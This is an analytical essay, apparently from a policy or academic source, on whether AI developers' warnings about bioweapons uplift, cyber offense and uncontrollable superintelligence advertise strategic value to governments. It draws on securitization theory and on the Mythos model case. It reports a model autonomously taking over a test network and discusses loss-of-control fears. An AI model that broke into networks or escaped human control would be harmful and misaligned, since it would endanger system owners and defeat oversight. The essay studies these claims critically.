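# Do warnings of catastrophic AI capabilities advertise AI developers' strategic value to governments?

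## What the warnings say and why governments listen

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them warn publicly that their current models, or their next ones, could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, or could escape human control. Critics reply that a company issuing such a warning also tells governments that it owns something a state would want. The developers answer that they mean the warnings and have evidence for them.

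Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 supports both readings with the same words. The company said it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

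A defence ministry official who reads this learns that hostile states and criminals may soon have a tool that breaks into the systems her country runs on. She also learns that a private American company already has this tool and expects its advantage to be short. If the model can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, it can presumably find them in a rival state's computers. Anthropic also wrote that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive" abilities with US officials, and it gave those abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The page is therefore both a warning and a description of strategic value, which means usefulness to a state's military, intelligence or geopolitical position, though the text doesn't settle why Anthropic wrote it.

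### Three kinds of claim

A catastrophic capability claim is a public statement that a current or future AI model could cause or enable mass harm. Most claims in this dispute concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or superintelligence.

Claims about biological weapons concern uplift, which is how much more an AI model helps a person carry out a harmful task than other available tools do. A model that only repeats textbook information gives no uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or outperform experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to such weapons. It also finds that the effect on actual risk is substantially uncertain, because making a weapon takes materials as well as knowledge and because uplift studies are hard to run.

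Cyber offense covers finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Warnings about it concern what a model can do by itself as much as what it can teach a human user.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The fear is that people could not control it, or that whoever did control it would dominate everyone else. The Mythos release also included this warning. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, quotes Anthropic's technical report on the model, in which the company calls it alarming that the world seems on course for "superhuman systems" without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

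Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Anthropic said its model had already found thousands of serious flaws, a claim about cyber offense that outsiders can test against existing software. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. The claim about superintelligence is a forecast, and an official who acts on it has to trust someone's judgement of where the technology is going.

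### Dual use

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines dual-use science as research and technology with beneficial applications that people could also misuse to cause harm. The idea comes from export controls and non-proliferation, and Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, points out that it came with the assumption that a technology has one main purpose, which is good or at least harmless, and that harm arises from a secondary use. That assumption is misleading here because a military or an intelligence agency may want exactly the ability that the warning describes, for the same purpose but under its own control.

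Cyber offense is the clearest case. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders better AI than attackers, lists core offensive and defensive abilities side by side and finds a large overlap. Its example is automated penetration testing, a simulated attack that reveals weak points. Defenders use the results to repair their systems, and attackers can use them to break in. A state has its own networks to protect and foreign networks to enter, so each improvement in a model is useful to it for both defense and offense.

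Warnings that AI could help novices make biological weapons are a much weaker advertisement to governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI could let terrorists carry out attacks that only states could manage before. Its example is what a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, might achieve with step-by-step guidance. But if only states could manage such attacks before, those states don't need the guidance. They already have trained microbiologists and laboratories, and most of them have renounced biological weapons by treaty. The related knowledge is also useful for drug discovery and diagnosis, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and a government would want some of it for defence against epidemics. But Amodei remarks that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, so owning the model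 does less to protect a country from biological attack than from hackers.

A developer who wanted only to impress generals would therefore be unwise to warn that AI could help amateurs produce pathogens. Such a warning may still lead officials to contact the company, since counterterrorism agencies need to know what the model can do. But they would do so because they were worried, and probably not because they wanted the capability for themselves. Governments would be more likely to want an AI that helped experts design new biological agents.

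The promised usefulness of superintelligence to a state is almost unlimited. Amodei asks his readers to imagine a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom a state could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one without it to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. But such a system is an asset to the state that owns it only if someone can control it. An official who believes only the warning about power has reason to hurry to build it, while one who also believes the warning about loss of control has reason to fear her own country's model as well as the enemy's.

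### A chronology

These kinds of warnings began before the companies started dealing with security agencies. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, quotes and dates four of the statements below: the 2019 and 2023 statements, the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic's June 2026 statement.

- June 2015: Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told a conference that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark as at least partly a joke. His blog posts of the same year, which *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints, were in earnest, and he wrote them before OpenAI existed.
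- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, and held back the full version for fear of malicious use. It released the model in stages over the year.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that develops no models, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a warning of 20,000 words, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.
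- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
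- 3 September 2026: Axios (2026) published an interview in which Altman called the next models "sobering for everybody".
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd, a remark that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown, the subject of PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In January he had thought one essentially impossible, as Puel (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

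### How an issue becomes a security issue

Usefulness explains why a government might want a model, but not how a company's statement about software becomes a matter of national survival, with the powers that go with that. The standard account comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of security studies, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They use the term securitization for the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

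Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of securitization. A securitizing actor, usually a person or body with some authority, declares a threat. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation or the climate. The actor also needs an audience, which may be the public or other members of an elite. The last part is extraordinary measures, such as force, secrecy or special powers, which people would not tolerate in a normal policy dispute. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a securitizing move. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments since 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

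Most of the Mythos announcement fits the scheme easily. Anthropic was the actor, and it named economies, public safety and national security as the things in danger. Parts of the audience responded quickly. According to SpaceWar's *The Day the Locks Broke*, the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to an unscheduled meeting about the model and wanted assurance that the banks were repairing their systems. Foreign-policy analysts also took up the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* forecasts greater risk to critical infrastructure, which includes dams, nuclear reactors and the electricity supply. In Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026), a defence analyst calls the officials' acceptance "modest evidence" that the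 danger is real, since outsiders do not know whether the officials had enough information to judge.

The extraordinary measures fit less well, because developers ask for different things at once. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 statements by US government bodies, technical organisations and news media, and distinguished threat language from risk language. Speakers using threat language name an adversary and press for urgent, exceptional action. Those using risk language look for the causes of possible harm and propose precautions within ordinary regulation. Amodei's essay contains both. He wants compulsory testing of models, similar to aviation safety testing, which is risk language. He also wants a coalition of democracies that denies advanced chips to its adversaries and builds classified computing capacity for AI, and officials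 can adopt either proposal without the other.

How governments respond to these warnings also varies by jurisdiction. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) treat stories of existential AI risk as securitizing moves that bring in political attention, authority and resources. Comparing official texts from 2023 to 2025, they conclude that the European Union handles AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of state infrastructure. Their method maps which words occur near each other in policy documents, so the results are better evidence of how governments write than of how any agency reacted to a given warning.

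Companies can also make national-security arguments without giving warnings, and can claim strategic value while asking for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and finds national-security arguments throughout. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets served the country's security best.

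### Four questions

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde study what happens when people accept that a threat is real. They deliberately do not "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat". The political scientist Rita Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, adds that they have no account of why actors securitize. A critic who shows that Anthropic made a securitizing move, and that officials accepted it, has therefore not shown that the company exaggerated, since people can securitize a real danger.

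Four questions about a warning should be kept separate: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and what effects it has. Each requires different evidence. Tests of models and records of attacks help show whether the warning is true, while what people said in private or gave up in public helps show whether they believe it. Contracts and favourable rules can show whether the speaker gained. Judging the warning's effects requires asking what the government would have done if the company had kept quiet.

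Critics and defenders of developers' warnings both tend to confuse whether the warnings benefit developers with whether they are sincere or true. Kherroubi Garcia compares the warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", an old sales tactic of the computer industry, and concludes that they are nothing but a way to manufacture public trust. He infers what developers believe from what they gain. Yet one of his own examples is the 2023 pause letter, whose publisher had no model to sell. In *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, the campaign group PauseAI keeps the questions further apart. It accepts that Mythos is dangerous but objects that Anthropic wants credit for managing a threat of its own making. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a true warning as proof that nobody profits from it.

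A largely true warning can serve the speaker while doing little about the danger, as a case from outside AI shows. In the 1990s, US officials under President Clinton presented environmental damage as a threat to national security. The damage was real, but Floyd found that the officials' policies did not match their rhetoric. The American people, whom the officials said they were protecting, gained little, and she judged that the administration itself was the beneficiary. She calls this an agent-benefiting securitization, in which those who present an issue as a security threat gain from doing so, for example by securing continued funding or a reason to exist. The subject nearly disappeared from the agenda under President George W. Bush.

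It is hard to establish whether a speaker believes the warning. If the speaker benefited and the public did not, Floyd thinks it reasonable to suppose that the benefit was the motive. This inference is weaker than the rest of her case, because a sincere official who loses a budget fight or can't get other departments to cooperate would leave much the same record as an insincere one, with strong warnings followed by little policy.

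## The case that warnings advertise strategic value

Critics have made this case mostly in interviews, newsletters and opinion columns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, found hardly any scholarly work that develops the opposition to talk of existential risk systematically. A reader therefore has to piece the argument together from remarks that different people made for different purposes. In full it runs:

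1. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful.
2. Security officials hear the claim and care about it.
3. People outside the company can rarely check it.
4. The company benefits if officials accept it.
5. Companies therefore have reason to make such claims, and to inflate them.

The conclusion combines two claims that need different support. A company has reason to warn of dangerous capabilities if officials are listening, if they see those capabilities as a source of power, and if the company benefits when they believe the warning. It has reason to exaggerate only if it is also unlikely to be caught. Neither claim shows that any company has warned or exaggerated for these reasons.

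### Danger as a sign of power

Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a machine that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle office email. Most dangerous products aren't sold by emphasising their danger. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that cigarette makers answered the science on smoking by calling for more research, and that the nuclear power industry has always played down the risk of accidents.

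A warning advertises a product only if the harm would come from the product doing well what somebody asks of it. A model that can break into computer networks meets this condition, but a reactor does not, because it is dangerous when it fails. A company that admits its chatbot often gets facts wrong also gives a warning, but it puts buyers off. Warnings about loss of control both advertise the product and put buyers off.

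If the critics are right, we should expect companies to talk more about dangers that make their technology look powerful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, makes roughly this complaint about Anthropic. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first safety policy the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would have written the same policy.

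Khlaaf thinks even a safeguard can serve as a claim that a model is powerful. Anthropic promises that its Claude models won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she calls this promise a magic trick and security theatre, because a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal them.

The idea that criticism can serve as publicity predates these disputes. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which Vice's *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* later applied to AI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) cites his definition: criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act addressed the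 fear of mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners turned attention to the harm that such software actually does. A rule against mass manipulation would do little for a job applicant whom the software misjudges.

By October 2026 the word's meaning had shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism by which companies deliberately promote the power of their own technology, whereas Vinsel used it for critics who spread a company's boast by mistake. Vinsel's charge also depends on the technology being weaker than its makers claim, since a critic who feared emotion AI would be right if it really could steer crowds.

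### Who is listening

Many of the critics focus on how the warnings affect investors and the public. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI bring press coverage and impress potential investors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

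An argument about investors doesn't automatically apply to governments. An investor buys a share of future profits and may never use the product, whereas a government wants to use an AI capability or control who else uses it, and it employs people who can test it.

Officials are paying attention to these warnings. According to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" while the government was also treating the company as a threat. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Senator Mark Warner repeated a general's account of authorised tests on government networks, in which Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. Warner used the account to argue for faster testing of models before release.

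But the general was describing a test and did not need to rely on Anthropic's claims. The company's warning may have persuaded officials to look at the model, but they could then judge it by its performance. The critics' argument is about warnings, and not just about powerful products, only if a warning gains the company something that the product alone would not.

### Who can check

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, and that the federal government required no transparency. Companies do publish system cards, which describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) compares the cards to the list of side effects in a drug advertisement, except that the companies volunteer them, and suggests that they do so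 because fear is excellent advertising. Its example is a frightening anecdote in the card for OpenAI's GPT-4. The anecdote left out human prompts and interventions. Readers couldn't have spotted the omission from the card itself, though one omission doesn't discredit every system card.

Military use makes checking even harder. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) observe in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that corporate secrecy hides the developers and military classification hides what armed forces do with their systems. For example, International Business Times UK notes that the National Security Agency has made no official statement about Warner's story, so the public has only a senator's report of what a general told him.

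Some outsiders can check such claims, however. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed that Mythos could take over a corporate network in 32 steps without help, the Future of Life Institute reported. The AI Security Institute later lost access to the model when the United States put export controls on it, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

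All this limits the incentive to exaggerate. Security agencies are probably the officials whose belief matters most to a developer, and they are also the most able to obtain a model and test it. A company that exaggerated what its current model can do would risk embarrassing itself in front of them. Forecasts about its next model, or about superintelligence, carry much less risk because there is nothing yet to test. The critics' suspicion is therefore most justified when warnings concern future systems or go to people who never see the model.

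### What belief is worth

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says that talk of existential risk helps technology companies by making their products sound sophisticated, encouraging investment, letting executives dominate the discussion of regulation, and drawing attention away from awkward legal questions about copyright and surveillance. Licensing also drew suspicion early on. When Sam Altman suggested that the US government license trusted developers, the head of a smaller rival, Stability AI, replied that licences "are a kinda moat", as quoted in The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all*.

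Khlaaf extends this to national security. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech enters the war business*, she says companies present themselves as protagonists in a near-civilisational struggle, so that any call for accountability looks like an attack on the national interest. The institute says they become "too strategically important to fail".

A warning can also harm a company if officials believe it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, and the company withdrew Mythos and a related model. This makes the gain from warnings less obvious than many critics assume, but it doesn't refute them, because their argument requires only that executives expected to benefit overall.

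Amazon appealed to national security without frightening anybody, which raises the question of why a company would warn at all. Amodei suggested an answer in his optimistic 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise AI "can come off like propagandists". People more readily believe a speaker who seems to be speaking against his own interest. If so, a warning may be the most credible way for a developer to claim that its technology is powerful, although Amodei was explaining why he had held back from praising AI, not proposing a way to sell it.

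### Manufactured metrics

Developers usually back their claims of power with test scores, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these scores are a form of display. Their argument comes from safety engineering. Before engineers accept a system for a critical use, they verify that it meets its specification and validate that it does its job where people will use it. Both steps require a defined use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general.

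AI developers mostly use general benchmarks. A model solves puzzles or answers questions from many fields, and people take its score as a sign of what it could do elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West say that a military buyer can learn very little from this about whether the model can gather intelligence or help to choose targets. They think the benchmarks persist because advocates of rapid adoption regard broad capability as proof of America's lead over China. The score becomes a "manufactured metric", used to display national advantage in place of evidence that the system works. A state can show off a nuclear weapon by exploding one, but there is no comparable way to show off software, and companies have a history of concealing how much human labour their apparently automatic systems relied on.

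The argument is strong against anyone who infers military usefulness from a general exam. It is weaker against the Mythos claims, because taking over a network is close to what an attacker would want to do. Khlaaf finds gaps in the evidence for those claims too, such as the missing false-positive rates, but there she is objecting to incomplete evidence about a relevant task.

The argument also applies only partly to warnings. A general benchmark can support a boast as easily as a warning, and Khlaaf and Myers West object to both when they serve to rush AI into military use under lower safety standards.

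### Deception, opportunism and selection

Critics who agree that warnings work as advertising often disagree about what the people giving them are thinking. Their accusations come in three versions.

In the harshest version of this argument, developers deliberately deceive by issuing warnings that they don't believe, or believe much less than they pretend. Marx comes close to saying this in the title of his essay, where he describes the industry as spreading fear to fill its pockets. Jones writes of "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Khlaaf also implies some intent when she calls the companies' framing "simply a cover" and, in remarks that the AI Now Institute lists, describes the Mythos announcement as "a marketing post". But in November 2026, according to the AI Now Institute, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

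Proving deception would take something like a private message in which an executive doubted the public warning. Kayser-Bril, who writes of the industry's "duplicity", relies instead on the fact that several executives, including Elon Musk, backed the pause letter of March 2023 and none of them paused. This is weak evidence, because a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still see no point in stopping alone. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out in reply that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of using fear to sell. The donation suggests that he was worried early on, but it doesn't show what other executives believed or what he did with the worry afterwards.

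A milder accusation is that developers believe their warnings but choose the timing, wording and audience for profit. Kayser-Bril reaches this view after imagining a secret meeting like the one tobacco executives held at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. He says it is more likely that AI executives saw how well the story worked and kept using it.

Altman said something similar about Anthropic in April 2026. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he expected some legitimate safety concerns, but thought fear was the most effective way to justify leaving a few trustworthy people in control of AI. He compared the Mythos release to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters to selected customers for $100 million. Altman is not a disinterested source, since he runs Anthropic's main competitor and has issued many warnings himself.

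The structural version of the argument doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. People give warnings for many reasons, and the warnings that are rewarded get repeated. Investors fund people who expect the technology to be enormous. Journalists would rather report on extinction than on error rates, and *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that media companies benefit from the subject too. Officials make time for threats to the state. A sincere warning that implies great power is therefore more likely to attract funding, coverage and official attention than an equally sincere warning that the product is unreliable.

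Serazio holds this version. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that this "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that Coxon's is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Coxon had left the company and was accusing it, so if even his warning helps to sell its products, the speaker's motives don't matter. *Views on AI aren't binary* had already argued that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to.

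*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) gives the most detailed structural analysis, comparing Amodei's essay with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, also from 2024. Barkett finds that both essays make the writer's company seem necessary to the future without naming it as a business, which he calls implicit indispensability. Both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the firm. They describe problems that the firm's research would solve, and they mention nobody else who might solve them. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, yet it is hard to imagine the future he describes without a company like his. He also disowns the role of prophet and then makes prophecies, a related habit that Barkett says is "not evidence of bad faith". Because two rivals with different temperaments wrote essays with the same underlying structure, Barkett infers that their companies' position helped to produce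 it.

Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of their similarity. He also makes no claim about whether the essays persuaded readers. Both essays are hopeful, so his analysis doesn't cover warnings directly, but it extends to them easily. A company that says dangerous AI is coming no matter who builds it makes a careful builder look necessary, and implies that it is that builder.

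The structural version is the most plausible of the three because it assumes the least about anyone's psychology, though it also proves the least. None of these works measures the filtering, which a researcher could do by comparing the coverage of flattering and unflattering warnings with equally good evidence. If this version is right, it gives readers a reason to discount how often they hear a warning, but no reason to think the warning is false.

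### The precedent of cyber threats

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, says in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that any discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area, must begin with the "serious incentives to overhype advanced technologies". He calls this securitization, using the word more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, since for him it already implies exaggeration. He sees a precedent in Washington's debate over cyber threats, in which people often exaggerated the danger of catastrophic cyberwar and emphasized it over espionage, which was more common but less dramatic.

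Lindsay thinks several groups benefit from the warnings. AI firms ask for safety rules that would burden smaller competitors, and defence contractors and procurement offices can point to the threat of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race for superintelligence. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true. Because a bullshitter doesn't need to keep track of the truth, as a liar does in order to hide it, he fits neither the deceptive nor the opportunistic version exactly. Lindsay also distinguishes the arrogant technologists who tell the stories from the "grifters" who amplify them for money.

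The danger from cyberattacks was real, but people exaggerated the form it would take. Something similar could happen with AI if officials prepared for a superintelligent enemy while criminals used chatbots for fraud. Lindsay's list of neglected problems includes commanders who trust automated systems too much and armed forces that spend on AI at the expense of their people.

The comparison is limited because contractors who warned of cyberwar were usually offering protection against somebody else's weapon, while an AI developer is warning about its own product, which officials can ask to see.

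### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

Warnings can also change policy through the people who prepare for the response. In March 2025 Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, described how predictions of a government takeover of AI might help cause one. By securitisation he means that AI, and decisions about it, gradually move from civilian and commercial circles into the national security world. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just won a defence contract.

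Leicht thought the takeover was far from certain, because private investors were already funding progress, competition among American companies was working well, and the technology seemed more useful to business than to the military. The technology investors in President Trump's coalition wanted the government not to interfere. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked mainly about civilian benefits and risks, although OpenAI stressed geopolitics.

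Why, then, did so many people speak as if the takeover were inevitable? Leicht names separate incentives:

- Developers could build an exclusive relationship with the government, and security arrangements that new competitors couldn't match.
- Defence firms could expect long-lasting contracts, and investors who were pleased at the prospect of them.
- Safety advocates faced an administration with little appetite for regulating a commercial technology. It might be more willing to make a strategic one safe and reliable.

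He adds that some people have a more innocent reason for saying that the security state will step in. They mean it as a vivid way of saying that AI will be a very big deal.

The prophecy then changes what everyone else does. Researchers and campaigners hear the leading figures in their field talk about national security, and they recast their own proposals in the same terms. Money and draft policies follow, and the question changes from whether to securitise AI to how to do it. Leicht jokes about people rushing to rename the safety institute, and Britain had in fact renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the month before.

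Much of Leicht's evidence against securitisation is now out of date. By mid-2026 the United States had put export controls directly on an AI model for the first time, and the president had ordered agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models. Predictions of securitisation may have helped bring it about. It is equally possible that the people making them were right about the technology, since both measures came after the release of a model that could break into networks. Leicht himself wrote that an external shock could easily outweigh the barriers he described. His account is better at explaining why so many people had stopped arguing about whether securitisation was a good idea than why the government acted when it did.

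### If the AI is as strong as the companies say

Several critics also claim that AI is weak or that AGI is close to impossible. The argument doesn't need this premise, which later events have made less plausible. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in April 2025 that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. A year later, Mythos was finding software flaws that nobody had reported and taking over a test network unaided. The kinds of flaw may have been familiar from the training data, but in that case the supposed limit doesn't exclude the abilities that matter to a security agency.

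In November 2025 Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He also called it "a big if" whether developers could remove humans from AI development. Axios reported that by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were saying their most powerful coding models were building themselves. This isn't AGI by his definition, but a near-zero probability through 2041 is now very hard to defend.

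Bender's case is weakened more, because more of it depends on this premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or near. When the BBC asked her in April 2026 why AI companies want people to be afraid of them, she spoke of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Khlaaf told the BBC that the story of an all-powerful, unreleasable Mythos had "a lot of cracks". Khlaaf's doubt is compatible with the British test, since a model can be very capable without being all-powerful, but Bender's is hard to reconcile with it where cyberattacks are concerned. Bender's other complaint, that the warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited workers, doesn't depend on AI being weak. But if the harms they warn of are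 also real, the warnings are not merely a distraction.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport doubts the technology without accusing the laboratories of lying. He thinks they believe their own inflated claims, and that they are ideologically committed to superintelligence and "far too weird" to behave reasonably.

The argument about incentives still stands without the premise that AI systems are weak. In one respect it is stronger, because a company with a real weapon has more to advertise than a company with a fake one. But without that premise, it no longer follows that officials can ignore the warning.

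Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project in June 2026, argues that Anthropic's own account of AI's risks reinforces an American tendency to see AI as a weapon in the competition with China. He doubts that AI will improve itself into an all-powerful system, but he accepts that Claude's ability to find vulnerabilities creates real risks. He objects that the government is responding through its security agencies when these risks affect everyone who uses software. The presidential order of 2 June provided for developers to give the government confidential access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Participation was voluntary, but Mueller thinks that any pre-release review of information technology by the security services is a serious matter. Anthropic published its statement on slowing or pausing AI two days after the order,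 so the statement can't have caused it. Mueller's claim therefore has to be about reinforcement, or about the company's earlier warnings.

Mueller's precedent is encryption. In the 1970s the US government classified encryption as a weapon, and for decades it tried to keep strong encryption away from civilians to protect its ability to spy. The example supports his fear of what happens to a technology once officials see it as a weapon. It fits the advertising argument less well. In Mueller's account, the state acted to preserve its surveillance, without any alarm from the makers of encryption, and its decision left innovators with fewer opportunities.

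## The case that the warnings are sincere

To defend the developers, one needs to show that they would probably give much the same warnings if they had nothing to gain, whether or not they do gain. Most of the evidence for this concerns other people. Some gave the same warnings before the companies existed, and some give them now with no share in the profits. The heads of several much richer companies have mostly declined to give them.

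### An older worry

Katja Grace, who studies how AI may develop, describes her early involvement with AI risk in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky for a better explanation of why AI risk deserved so much effort. Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI and published a chapter on them that year in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection. The next year, still not very convinced, Grace went to stay with people who shared his worry and argued with them for a few months. There were about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco, and many more who commented on blogs.

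Grace led a 2016 survey of AI experts in which the median answer gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. The survey predates Anthropic, founded in 2021, so the concern can't have begun as publicity for that company. It doesn't rule this out for DeepMind or OpenAI, which were founded in 2010 and 2015.

Some of the founders heard warnings about AI from people who wanted to stop them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they recall telling Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also recall advising Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his plan to keep making AI systems larger.

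One of Grace's readers made the critics' reply in a comment on her post, saying that the companies didn't invent the idea but may still be using it, just as toothpaste makers didn't invent tooth decay. Another reader added that people who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to found an AI company. On that account, the founders' worry is both real and convenient, because anyone who promotes superintelligence can hardly avoid discussing risk.

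People were already arguing about superintelligence in 2009. That history also supports some claims better than others, and it can't confirm what Anthropic said in 2026 about a particular model's ability to break into computers.

### The richest companies

If warning of catastrophe raises a company's value, the largest technology companies should be doing it too. By December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies, and most of their leaders had dismissed the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that an AI overlord was nothing to worry about. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level. In *The New Yorker* later that year, Jensen Huang of Nvidia,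 which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, telling *60 Minutes* that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

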